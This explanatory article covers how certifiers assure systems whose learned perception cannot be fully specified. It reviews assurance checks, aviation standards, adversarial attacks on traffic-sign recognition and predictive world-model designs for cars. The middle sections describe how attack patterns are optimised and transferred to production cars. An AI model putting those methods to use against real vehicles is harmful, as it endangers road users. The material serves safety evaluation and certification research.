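# Certifying AI systems whose perception cannot be guaranteed

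## What does it mean to certify a system that learned to see?

A self-driving car reads road signs with a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following written rules. A few stickers on a stop sign can make such a network misread it as a speed limit sign, though a person would still see a stop sign. An official certifying the car has to decide whether it may drive even though its network can make such mistakes.

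Certification is a formal ruling by an authority or an accredited body that people may use a system for a stated purpose under stated conditions. Aviation has taken the practice furthest. European Union law makes certification the primary way of verifying that an aircraft complies with the rules, as Stoppa (2025) notes in *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems*. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft in Europe, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does so in the United States. Before either agency rules, the manufacturer must provide assurance, which is justified confidence that the system is safe enough.

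Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains the certifier's position with a thought experiment. If an oracle that is never wrong declared a piece of landing software suitable for an aircraft, the official could approve it at once, knowing nothing about who built it or how. Real officials have no oracle, so they need a set of properties that together suffice for approval, and reasons to believe that the particular product has them. They cannot be certain that it does, except perhaps when the product is impractically simple, which is why they look so hard at how a product was developed.

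### How engineers assure software that they wrote

Most of the vocabulary used to certify these systems is older than machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, start from the hazard, a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. At a level crossing, where a road runs across a railway, the hazard is a car on the tracks when a train arrives. Engineers can eliminate this hazard by building a bridge, or reduce it by installing barriers, but barriers create a new hazard because they can trap a car between them.

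A requirement states what the system must bring about in the world, such as that no car enters the crossing while a train is near. A specification states how the system will do that. For example, when a sensor on the track detects a train, the controller lowers the barriers within ten seconds. Both depend on assumptions about the surroundings, such as the top speed of the trains, and Bloomfield and Rushby think those assumptions are often the most fault-prone part of the job. For a vehicle, many of them go into the operational design domain (ODD), which is the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers designed it for.

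Validation means judging whether a system that met its requirements would be safe in the surroundings where it operates. Verification means checking a specification against a requirement, or a program against its specification, which engineers can in principle do with perfect accuracy. An assurance case then ties the results into a structured argument from the evidence to a top claim. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), the top claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life.

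*ML meets aerospace*, by Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, describes the fixed order of steps an aircraft maker follows in certification. Engineers list the aircraft's functions and allocate them to systems. They classify each possible failure by its effect, from catastrophic to no effect, and set a permitted probability per flight hour for it. This determines the design assurance level, a grade from A (most critical) to E that sets how rigorously the developers must work. The detailed standards for software and hardware apply only after these steps.

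The standards run to many objectives, and at a workshop in December 2015 the FAA set a group of specialists to boil them down. They ended up with three properties. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, insist that these restate old principles and add no new ones. In the version that Bloomfield and Rushby use, they are three checks:

- Intent: the specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements. If the barriers drop within ten seconds of the signal, is the road closed before the fastest train gets there?
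- Correctness: the implementation does what the specification says. Does the controller really lower the barriers in ten seconds, in frost and after a power cut too?
- Innocuity: whatever the implementation contains beyond what the requirements call for does no unacceptable harm. A programmer who needs a few trigonometric functions usually installs a whole library, and the rest of the library has to be harmless.

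(Holloway draws the first line slightly differently. His version of intent runs from what the stakeholders want to the written record of it, so it takes in some of what Bloomfield and Rushby call validation.)

A product can pass one check and fail another. Software that faithfully carries out a mistaken requirement has correctness without intent.

All three require someone to understand the component almost completely. To confirm intent, an engineer must show that a property holds in every circumstance the requirements cover, which takes reasoning as well as test samples. Showing correctness in practice means tracing each piece of the program back to the requirement it implements. To judge the surplus parts harmless, the engineer must first know which parts are surplus. Tests support this understanding but cannot replace it, because aviation requires failure rates too low for any feasible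 number of tests to demonstrate.

### Perception, world model and action

A crossing controller needs only one fact, whether a train is coming, and a sensor on the track supplies it. A self-driving car needs many more, so its perception subsystem turns sensor data into a world model, which describes the road layout, the signs, the other road users and where each seems to be heading. Bloomfield and Rushby also include in the model knowledge of how things move, such as braking distances, tyre friction and human reaction times. The action subsystem uses the model to predict how the scene will develop and chooses what to do.

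The split matters because the two subsystems pose different problems. Conventional software can check a planned manoeuvre, since engineers know the physics of braking and can write it down, but the check is worthless if the world model is wrong. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the perception software labelled her a vehicle, then "other", then switched between the two, then settled briefly on a bicycle. With each change of label, the object tracker failed to establish where she was going. Uber's way of combining its sensors was particularly poor, and developers now have better methods, but Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody knows how to provide assurance for those either.

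### Where a learned network breaks the checks

Intent is the first difficulty, because nobody can write the full specification. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) uses the example of a pedestrian. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which excludes anyone in a wheelchair. "Person" is closer to what the engineers meant, but a computer still cannot use the word to determine which pixels make up a person. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers a formal definition in terms of leg, torso, arm and head, and observes that these parts cannot be specified either.

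When a system learns to see, its training examples take the place of a specification. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the car industry's main standard for functional safety, objects that a training set is necessarily incomplete, whereas the standard assumes that developers have specified the behaviour in full. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) adds that developers cannot fully verify behaviour they cannot fully specify.

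Engineers can still specify some of what a learned detector must do. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) write that a requirement on pedestrian detection can include a detection range for each kind of scenario, bounds on timing and uncertainty, and the range of lighting, clothing and occlusion that the detector has to handle. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a method for building an assurance case for a learned component, gives a worked example in which the detector draws a box around each pedestrian, and no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would hold the whole person.

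Engineers can test that, but only if somebody has already marked the pedestrians in the test images. A detector that draws no boxes at all also passes the test, so other requirements have to catch the misses. The AMLAS guidance describes a "semantic gap" between what people implicitly want from the component and what the requirements state, and expresses doubt that anyone can formalise a complete set of requirements for open surroundings. Industry practice looks similar. One engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) described high-level metrics for safety, performance and comfort as very different from a traditional specification.

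Correctness fails for another reason, which is that no requirement mentions a trained network's weights. In conventional avionics, an auditor can trace any piece of code to the requirement that demanded it, or any requirement to its code. The counterpart of code in a trained network is a set of weights, often millions of them, which training adjusted until the outputs came out right. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) also identifies this missing link between requirements and implementation as the point of failure. Once its developers freeze the weights, a network is as repeatable as other software, so the paper's further claim that a network does not reliably give the same output for the same input is misleading. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer correctly explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable,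 but the logic behind them comes from correlations in the data rather than from requirements that a person wrote.

The usual measure of thorough testing also stops working for neural networks. Testers of conventional software record which parts of the code their tests have run. Code that no test reaches either lacks a test or was never asked for, so this measure helps check both correctness and innocuity. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can therefore score 100% coverage, so the score doesn't measure how good the tests were. Innocuity also has a deeper problem, which is that nobody can separate the weights that serve a requirement from those that are surplus.

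A system can pass one of the three checks without fully passing the others. Daw and Holloway cite a neural network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. Its assessors established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because of doubts about how well the data represented real operation.

Some neural networks can be verified completely, so the trouble is not with neural networks as such. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) deals with networks that have a formal ground truth, meaning an exact statement of the right answer for every input, and a finite grid of possible inputs. A computer can compare the network's output with the right answer at every point on the grid and correct the errors that remain, without anyone having to understand the weights. This doesn't work for camera images, because no formula determines which ones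 contain a pedestrian and there are too many possible images to check. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with about 24,000 digits.

The aviation industry accepts most of this analysis. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) compared existing standards with the way developers build learned systems and, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, concluded that traditional methods are not enough on their own. A dedicated standard, ED-324, is still a draft. EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, has set a target date of 31 December 2026 for it.

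### Trust the network less, or make it earn trust

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two responses, which they call the dependability and trustworthiness perspectives. They argue for dependability, so their account of trustworthiness deserves some caution.

On the dependability view, a safety claim should never rest on a component that nobody understands. Engineers treat the network as an untrusted black box and rest the claim on the parts around it, which they can build conventionally and put through the three checks. The clearest example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a block of airspace. Conventional navigation software knows where the drone is and conventional guidance software can turn it back, so for this hazard the certifier does not need to know what the onboard network is doing. Designers can sometimes get the same benefit by changing the task. For example, a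 driverless shuttle on an isolated track does not need sophisticated perception. In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe the choice as one between "safe use of AI" and "safe AI", and say that pursuing "safe AI" typically provides little credible assurance.

This protection has drawbacks. A simple emergency-braking guard can prevent some forward collisions, but an American study sorted accidents with human drivers into 37 categories, and sudden braking is an unattractive remedy for most dangers. A guard with better perception could detect danger earlier and respond more gently, but for a car in traffic, better perception generally means a learned network.

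The best argument for the trustworthiness view is that if a system must see, somebody has to build a network that sees well and collect evidence for trusting it. AMLAS and EASA's guidance both take this approach. Developers state requirements for the learned component as precisely as they can and gather data that suits the intended operating conditions. They measure the network's performance on data it has not trained on, check how it reacts to small disturbances, and document the path from raw data to finished weights. None of this lets anyone understand the network as an engineer understands a crossing controller. The approach assumes that disciplined development and measured performance justify limited trust.

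Bloomfield and Rushby reply that no strong method guarantees that a network that works on its training examples will work on all similar ones, and that advocates of trustworthiness often fail to assess realistically how much confidence the potential harms require. Their reply is hard to answer for the most critical functions. It has less force for less critical ones, and they acknowledge that many applications need less assurance than a safety-critical vehicle does.

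Most real systems need some of both. Bloomfield and Rushby place systems on a spectrum according to how much their assurance cases rely on the learned part. They expect layers: a guard that itself uses learned perception, a simpler guard behind it, and conventional software at the bottom. EASA's guidance takes a similar approach. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that when developers cannot gain full insight into a model's internal logic, the agency expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk.

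Neither view is enough on its own in the case of the stop sign. Suppose engineers add a guard whose only job is to make the car halt at stop signs. If the guard detects signs with a camera and a second network, the same stickers may fool both networks, and somebody has to show why they would not. If it uses a stored map instead, conventional software can do the job until a road crew puts up a sign that is not on the map, and then the car depends on the original network again.

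## How can stickers make a classifier misread a stop sign?

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment with the stickered stop sign. Researchers already knew how to alter a digital image so slightly that a person sees no difference but a network mislabels it. An input altered to cause such a mistake is called an adversarial example. It was much less clear whether such alterations would work on a real object, which a camera sees from changing distances and angles.

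The team built two classifiers, networks that take a picture of a single sign and output its type. One learned 17 common American signs and got 91% of its test images right. The other learned German signs, but with American stop signs in place of German ones, because the team had no German stop signs to photograph. It got 95.7% of its test images right, and 99.4% of a set of 181 stop sign photographs the team had taken itself.

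An attacker can fool a network on a single photograph by using a computer to search for a small change to the pixels that produces a chosen wrong label. A pattern tuned to one photograph may stop working when the camera moves, so Eykholt and colleagues scored each candidate pattern by its average effect over many images. They made these images by photographing signs from various distances and angles and adding artificial changes in brightness and position. They also confined the pattern to patches that look like graffiti, since drivers are used to vandalised signs. The search relied on full access to the classifier's weights.

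The laboratory test used photographs of a real stop sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. With abstract black and white stickers on the sign, the first classifier output "speed limit 45" in all 15 images, which is the 100% success rate that people usually quote. Some of the scores were close. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the network gave the speed limit a score of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31. A different set of stickers, with the words LOVE and HATE, worked in only 10 of the 15 images.

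Then they fixed a phone to a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame of the video. The abstract stickers produced "speed limit 45" in 84.8% of those frames. A similar set worked against the second classifier in 80% of the laboratory images and 87.5% of the video frames.

However, the researchers cropped each image to the sign by hand before giving it to the classifier, which was not running in a car. When they used a rougher, partly random crop, the first classifier output the speed limit about 70% of the time, although it still misread the sign about 90% of the time.

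### Why accurate networks have such errors

The usual explanation is that a network learns whatever correlations between pixels and labels help it classify the training images. Nothing in training specifies that the word STOP matters more than the shade of red. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, observed that detectors even "remember" the background in which an object usually appears.

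One experiment gives some idea of how far a network's cues can differ from a person's. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to make patterns that a detector would take for a stop sign, leaving out one feature at a time. Without the text, only 19% of people's answers identified a stop sign, but the detector reported one in 82% of images. With shape, colour, text and pattern all removed, the detector still reported one in 54%. The researchers had tuned these images to fool the detector, so the results show which features an attack can do without, but not how the network weighs those features on an ordinary sign.

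Many small changes to an image can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. Both of Eykholt's classifiers took colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. A much simpler classifier might multiply each number by a weight of +1 or −1 and add up the results, with a high total meaning "stop sign". If random noise moves every number up or down by one unit, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically shifts by about 55, the square root of 3,072. Someone who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that they all lower the total, which then falls by 3,072. Near any given image, real networks behave enough like this sum for attacks to exploit. Stickers change a few of the numbers a lot instead of all of them a little, but they also push the total in a chosen direction.

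This also helps with a puzzle that Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) raised in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. If misread images lie close to almost every image, why does the classifier do so well on its test? They answer that misread images take up a tiny share of the space of possible images, perhaps as thin "bubbles" or "tubes". Ordinary photographs almost never land in one, but a deliberate search finds one quickly. An accuracy of 95.7% on ordinary photographs is therefore almost no guide to how the network behaves when somebody is searching for its errors.

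### Classifiers and detectors

Lu and colleagues wrote their paper mainly to object that Eykholt's team had attacked the wrong kind of system. A classifier alone isn't enough for a car, because the car's images aren't already cropped to the signs. The car needs a detector, which finds the objects in a whole scene, draws a box around each and labels them. Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos from the sticker experiment, and both found the altered stop signs about as well as the ordinary ones.

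Lu and colleagues suggested several reasons why the stickers did not fool detectors. Detectors place their boxes inexactly, so the pattern's position within the box keeps changing. The classifier's images were closely cropped and resized, which removed most of the effect of distance and angle and made the original attack look more robust than it was. YOLO also based each prediction on at least 64 by 64 pixels and could use the sign's surroundings. They did not claim that detectors were immune, only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that could fool one.

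That changed before the end of the year, when Lu, Sibai and Fabry published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, extended their averaging to signs of different sizes and positions in the picture. Their new stickers hid a stop sign from YOLO v2 in 85% of video frames in the laboratory and 63.5% outdoors, at distances of up to 30 feet. A poster designed against YOLO also hid the sign from Faster R-CNN, in 85.9% of frames indoors and 40.2% outdoors.

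Other groups soon fooled detectors. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the altered stop sign in *ShapeShifter* (2018) made Faster R-CNN detect a person with high confidence. Zhao and colleagues reached success rates of up to 92.4% at distances of 1 to 25 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees. So Lu and colleagues were right that tests on a classifier are a poor guide to how a detector will behave, but their reasons for doubting that anyone could fool a detector did not hold up. Their objection also applies to using tests on a detector to predict how a car will behave.

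### Four cars on a car-park roof

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent production car models, which they borrowed or rented. The cars came from best-selling brands in the United States and are kept anonymous by agreement with the makers. Together they had five sign-reading functions, two for stop signs and three for speed limits. The researchers reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign, including the one from Eykholt's team.

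Carmakers do not publish their networks, so an attacker has to design the stickers against a substitute network and hope that they also work on the car. Wang and colleagues used two substitutes for each method. With three methods and five functions, this made 30 combinations, and they drove past the sign three times for each.

Every car recognised every sign without stickers, and 28 of the 30 combinations had no effect when stickers were added. The other two both hid the stop sign from the same car's stop-sign function in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks carried over to an unfamiliar network. One of the two successful combinations used the Eykholt method, whose published rate for carrying over was only 18.9%, while the method with the best published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car.

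With only three runs per combination, an attack that works half the time would fail every run in one case out of eight. The 84 failed runs together make it very unlikely that such attacks usually work that well, but the success rate for any single combination remains uncertain. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts the total sales of five brands, though they tested only one model from each of four.

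Wang and colleagues found a likely reason for many of the failures. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still acted on the missing sign. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept it until they had passed the spot, a behavior the researchers call spatial memorization.

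Memory can't be the whole explanation. The car without it resisted every attack, and the car that missed the stop sign had it.

### Twenty chances to see a sign

This kind of memory makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to fake one. The car remembers a sign after detecting it once, so an attack that hides a sign has to work at every moment when the car could detect it, while a fake sign has to fool the car only once.

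If a car makes 20 independent attempts to detect a sign as it approaches, stickers that have a 90% chance of hiding the sign on each attempt will hide it throughout with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. A fake sign that has a 10% chance of fooling the car on each attempt will fool it at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The fake sign is therefore about seven times as likely to affect the car, even though the stickers are nine times as effective on each attempt.

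Speed matters too, because a slower car gets more chances to detect the sign. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph, the limit on the car-park roof, and started about 50 metres from the sign, so each approach took about 22 seconds. At 30 mph it would take less than four. If the car gets one chance per second and the stickers work 90% of the time at each chance, they would hide the sign for the whole approach about 10% of the time at 5 mph and about 66% of the time at 30 mph. If memory does explain the failed attacks, the slow test made the cars look less vulnerable to sign-hiding attacks than they would be on a road.

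These figures assume that the 20 chances are independent, which is doubtful. Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene in nearly the same light, so a detector that misses the sign in one will probably miss it in the next. In the extreme case where all 20 chances have the same outcome, the hidden sign stays hidden 90% of the time and the fake one appears 10% of the time. The rates for a real car lie somewhere between these and the rates for independent chances, and only measurements on the car can narrow the range.

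Success also depends on distance. Wang and colleagues tested the Eykholt stickers on the research detector the stickers were designed to fool. The stickers hid the sign in every frame from 25 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres. Wang and colleagues' formula accounts for this by multiplying the success rates at different distances, although it still treats the chances within each distance band as independent. By that calculation, stickers that hide the sign in an average of 56.8% of frames hide it for the whole approach only 6.6% of the time.

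Errors are least independent from one look to the next when their cause moves with the car. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, put a nearly transparent sticker with faint dots on the camera lens instead of altering the object. In a simulation of such a sticker, a classifier's accuracy on street signs fell from 64% to 18%. The same dots appear in every frame, so looking at the sign again gives much less protection.

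### Later tests on production cars

In a 2025 test, Ma and colleagues placed fake signs that resembled street art or advertising in front of cars from two leading brands. The patterns were designed to make the cars detect a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign. The team drove past ten times in each scenario, clearing the car's memory between runs, and the fake sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs. This fits the prediction that making a car detect a fake sign is easier than hiding a real one, but the attack was also newer than those Wang and colleagues had tried, which may explain some of its success.

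The other test is harder to reconcile with the idea that memory protects a car against hidden signs. In *Trapped by Their Own Light*, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025) put reflective patches on a Japanese 30 km/h sign. The patches match the sign's colour until headlights shine on them. They tested a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan e-Note, with 20 runs per car for each version of the sign. The Yaris recognised the plain sign in 19 runs and the altered one in 8, while the e-Note recognised them in 18 and 5. The published success rates of 60% and 75% count every miss of the altered sign, without subtracting the misses on the plain sign (one for the Yaris and two for the e-Note).

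These runs took place at 5 km/h from 50 metres away, so each lasted about 36 seconds. If a car had one independent chance per second to detect the sign and remembered any detection, the patches would have to work about 98.6% of the time each second to hide the sign in 60% of runs. Either the patches were that reliable or the misses came in long unbroken stretches. Tsuruoka and colleagues favour an explanation that allows for both, that the disturbance is continuous because the material reflects light straight back towards the headlights for the whole approach.

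Much of the newest research still tests only the neural network. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) attacked the same type of German-sign classifier as Eykholt's with patterns printed on A4 paper. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, fooled 12 research models from up to 20 metres away with a near-infrared display. These experiments reveal new kinds of error, but a certifier can't learn from them how often a car would act on one. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks with a misdetection rate of more than 70% had no effect on the overall driving system once tracking, planning and control were included.

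### What a certifier can take from this

A network's failure rate can overstate or understate a vehicle's. The method that worked 89.8% of the time on research networks never worked on the four cars. The method that worked 18.9% of the time on those networks hid the stop sign from one car in all three runs when the stickers were designed against one substitute network, but in none when they were designed against the other. To estimate the vehicle's failure rate from the network's, a certifier would need to know how many chances the car has to detect the sign, what information it retains, and how much its misses cluster.

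A good result for the whole car can also be misleading. A car might read every sign on a test track even if its detector misses each sign in most frames, because it remembers a sign after detecting it once. The same weakness would matter far more for pedestrians, because they move, and remembering where someone stood a minute ago is little use. Memory can also preserve a single false detection until the car has passed the spot, so a design that protects against hidden signs increases the risk from fake ones.

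A test result for one function also does not carry over to another. The car that missed the stop sign recognised the speed limit sign in every run under attack, so a certifier who had tested only speed limit signs would have found nothing wrong.

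## Why do people still read the sign, and can machines correct themselves the same way?

A driver approaching a stop sign covered in stickers already knows that there is a junction ahead, that junctions like this one usually have stop signs, and that people put stickers on things. Top-down correction means using such knowledge and expectations to guide or overrule the reading of sensor data. The classifiers in the sticker experiments worked only bottom-up, computing each label from the pixels of a single image.

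### Perception as a hypothesis

Bottom-up perception has to infer causes from their effects. Many different scenes can produce the same image (a small sign nearby and a large one far away, for instance), so the image alone is not enough to determine what is there. In the 1860s the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that perception also works in the other direction, using the brain's existing beliefs to predict what the senses should detect. The psychologist Richard Gregory later compared perceptions to scientific hypotheses, which the brain tests against the evidence.

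The modern form of this idea is predictive processing. The review *Predictive Processing in Cognitive Robotics* (2021) describes it as the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and sends upwards only the prediction error, the difference between prediction and input, to correct the prediction. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard turned this into a computational model of the visual cortex. Karl Friston's "free energy" theory extends it to movement. In his theory, the brain predicts that the hand is in a certain place, and the hand moves there to remove the error.

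Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, propose building self-driving cars along these lines, and they describe the theory as widely accepted. That is a fair description of its modest claim, that expectations shape what people see. *Context in object detection* (2025) describes how surroundings help people identify a partly hidden object. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, note that the visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than feedforward ones. But these facts fit any theory in which higher areas of the brain influence lower ones. The more ambitious claim, that the brain's core function is to minimise prediction error, still has opponents, and Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, offered their software to both supporters and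 opponents. Jha and colleagues justify their design on engineering grounds, so it doesn't depend on whether that claim is true.

### Altered images sway people too

Elsayed's team also ran an experiment that complicates the contrast between people and machines. They gave each of ten networks an extra layer that blurs images roughly as the eye does. Then they altered photographs so that the networks would mistake a cat for a dog, a spider for a snake or broccoli for cabbage, or vice versa. They showed the pictures to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second each, followed by a scrambled pattern.

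People made more mistakes on these pictures than on pictures with the same alteration flipped upside down, so the alteration did more than spoil the image. In another condition, people saw, for example, an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and had to say whether it was a cat or a dog. More than half the time, they chose the class that the picture had been altered towards.

With no time limit, people generally classified the altered pictures correctly. A glimpse leaves the brain little time for feedback, so Elsayed and colleagues suggest that top-down or lateral connections protect people who can look for longer. Their other explanation is that people may be just as vulnerable to some other set of images that nobody has found. Such images could have gone unnoticed because nobody can search a brain for errors the way an attacker searches a network.

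Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that adversarial changes to an image slightly bias people's judgments, even with unlimited viewing time. They showed people two nearly identical versions of one photograph and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. In three experiments with almost 400 people each, the choices leaned the way the networks predicted, by 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. The bias grew with the size of the alteration, which ranged from 2 to 16 steps on the 255-step scale of pixel brightness.

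The task left people no other basis for choosing between the two pictures, so the result doesn't mean that drivers misread signs for the same reason networks do. Veerabadran and colleagues stress that in ordinary viewing, people's answers depend mainly on a picture's real content, while the network's depend mainly on the alteration. Other experiments disagree about how much human and machine vision have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can reliably anticipate the label a machine will give. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports weak agreement, which fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and of possible answers. Human vision therefore shows engineers that a system can resist these alterations far better than the networks do, but it doesn't show that a system can be immune to them.

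### A car that predicts its own sensor readings

In the design that Jha and colleagues propose, the world model comes first and the sensors correct it. One cycle goes like this:

1. The world model holds what the car currently takes to be around it, such as a van 40 metres ahead in the same lane.
2. The model projects this forward and predicts what each sensor's software will report next. Jha and colleagues would predict detected objects and not raw pixels, although they leave the best choice to experiment.
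3. Each sensor's software compares its reading with the prediction and returns the prediction error.
4. If the error is small, the model makes a modest adjustment and the cycle starts again.
5. If the error is large, the system treats it as a surprise and calls on a second, slower level, which has general knowledge and can reason about the cause.

Predictions also make sensor data easier to interpret. A program looking for lane markings can start where the lanes were a moment ago and find worn paint that a fresh search would miss.

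The first level resembles a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity from noisy measurements. The filter predicts the quantity, measures it, and moves its estimate part of the way from the prediction to the measurement. The fraction it moves is P/(P + R), where P is the variance (the squared uncertainty) of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. If the model predicts the van at 40 metres, give or take 1, and the radar measures 43, give or take 2, the fraction is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and the new estimate is 40.6 metres.

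If the radar reports 60 metres instead, the same formula gives 44, where there is probably no van. An error of 20 metres, when the combined uncertainty is only about 2.2, probably means that something has gone wrong. A basic Kalman filter averages the reading in anyway, whereas Jha and colleagues' design first looks for the cause of the error.

A world model also contains categories, such as van and bicycle, that can't be averaged. For these, the system can keep several candidate models and favour the one with the smallest prediction errors. If an object might be a bicycle or a pedestrian, one candidate predicts that it will move with the traffic and the other that it will cross, and the system can usually tell which is right from the next few frames.

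### The bicycle on the back of the van

To illustrate a surprise, Jha and colleagues describe a car on a motorway behind a van with a bicycle painted on its rear doors. From a distance, the object detector labels the van correctly. Closer up, it detects the painting and changes the label to "bicycle". The model had predicted a van, so the error is large and the second level takes over. This level has a rule that bicycles may not use motorways (Jha and colleagues ignore the exceptions), so it infers that the object is still a van. Uber's tracker, by contrast, discarded the pedestrian's history each time the label changed.

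The second level can respond to a surprise in three ways.

The system can adjust its sensors. If only one disagrees with the prediction, the system can ignore that sensor for a few frames and rely on the others. In fog, when cameras lose the lane markings, it can infer the lanes from the movements of neighbouring cars, which radar still detects.

The system can adjust its model. When readings from many sensors conflict with the prediction at once, the world has probably changed, perhaps because a pedestrian has stepped into the road. In extreme cases the system discards the model and rebuilds it from a few frames of bottom-up perception.

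Or it can move the car. If low sun dazzles the cameras, the car can change lanes into the shade of a lorry.

The second level should also prevent surprises. If a lorry blocks the view, the second level can add a "ghost" to the model, a vehicle that might be behind the lorry, and assign it a low probability. The car then plans a manoeuvre that is safe whether or not the vehicle exists. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a related case, based on a 2020 Tesla crash in Taiwan, in which a vehicle that the system has tracked for some time suddenly disappears. The second level can add an undetected object that may be hiding the vehicle to the model, and the car can start driving cautiously.

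The goal is a model that is "safely approximate", meaning that any action that is safe in the model must also be safe in the real world. The reverse need not hold, so the model may contain dangers that do not exist. Jha and colleagues claim that the second level's activities all make the model more conservative and so can only make it safer. That is true of ghosts, but it doesn't seem true of the van. If a cyclist really has strayed onto the motorway, the rule makes the model less safe by replacing a slow, fragile road user with a fast, solid one.

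### How much should the car trust its expectations?

Bayes' rule shows how to weigh an expectation against a sensor reading. The odds of one explanation over another after the reading equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times as likely the reading is under the first explanation as under the second.

Suppose a map and the layout of a junction make it 98% likely that a sign is a stop sign and 2% likely that it is a speed limit sign, or odds of 49 to 1. The classifier then outputs "speed limit", which it does 50 times as often for speed limit signs as for stop signs. The odds become 49 to 50, so the probability of a stop sign falls to about 49%, and the car has good reason to slow down and look again. If the car had started with even odds, the probability would have fallen to about 2%, and it would have driven on.

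Looking again helps the system more when it provides a different kind of evidence, such as an octagonal outline or the behaviour of other cars at the junction. A second "speed limit" reading would lower its belief in the stop sign to 2% if it counted as independent evidence, but readings from successive frames of the same stickers are not independent.

The figure of 50 is also suspect if it comes from tests on ordinary signs. Eykholt's stickers succeeded in 84.8% of video frames. If the classifier recognises 95% of real speed limit signs, the ratio for a stickered sign is only about 1.1, and the probability that it is a stop sign should stay near 98%. But the car cannot simply use the ratio of 1.1, because the sign may not have been attacked.

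Strong expectations are dangerous when the sign really has changed. Suppose a road crew has replaced a speed limit sign with a stop sign, and the classifier reads it correctly. If the car had 98% belief in the old sign, the same arithmetic lowers that to 49%, and the car again slows down. But if its designers set its belief in the map at 99.9%, the odds start at 999 to 1 and fall only to about 20 to 1. The car still has 95% belief in the old sign and may drive past the stop sign without stopping.

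A designer can reduce this problem by making the car slow down even when it considers a stop sign unlikely, since missing one is worse than braking for nothing. A threshold of 5% would just miss the new sign in this example, which has a probability of 4.8%. A lower threshold would catch it but cause more needless braking. Designers of production cars that remember a sign until they have passed it face a crude version of the same choice. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) makes a similar criticism of measures of surprise in general, arguing that they should detect changes in the surroundings and not only deviations from a fixed model.

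### A car that cannot see red cars

Jha and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of their design, which is that prediction error measures whether the world model agrees with the sensors, and both can be wrong in the same way. If the perception system cannot detect red cars, for example, the world model contains none and predicts none, and the next sensor readings match the prediction. The prediction error stays small until the vehicle hits a red car.

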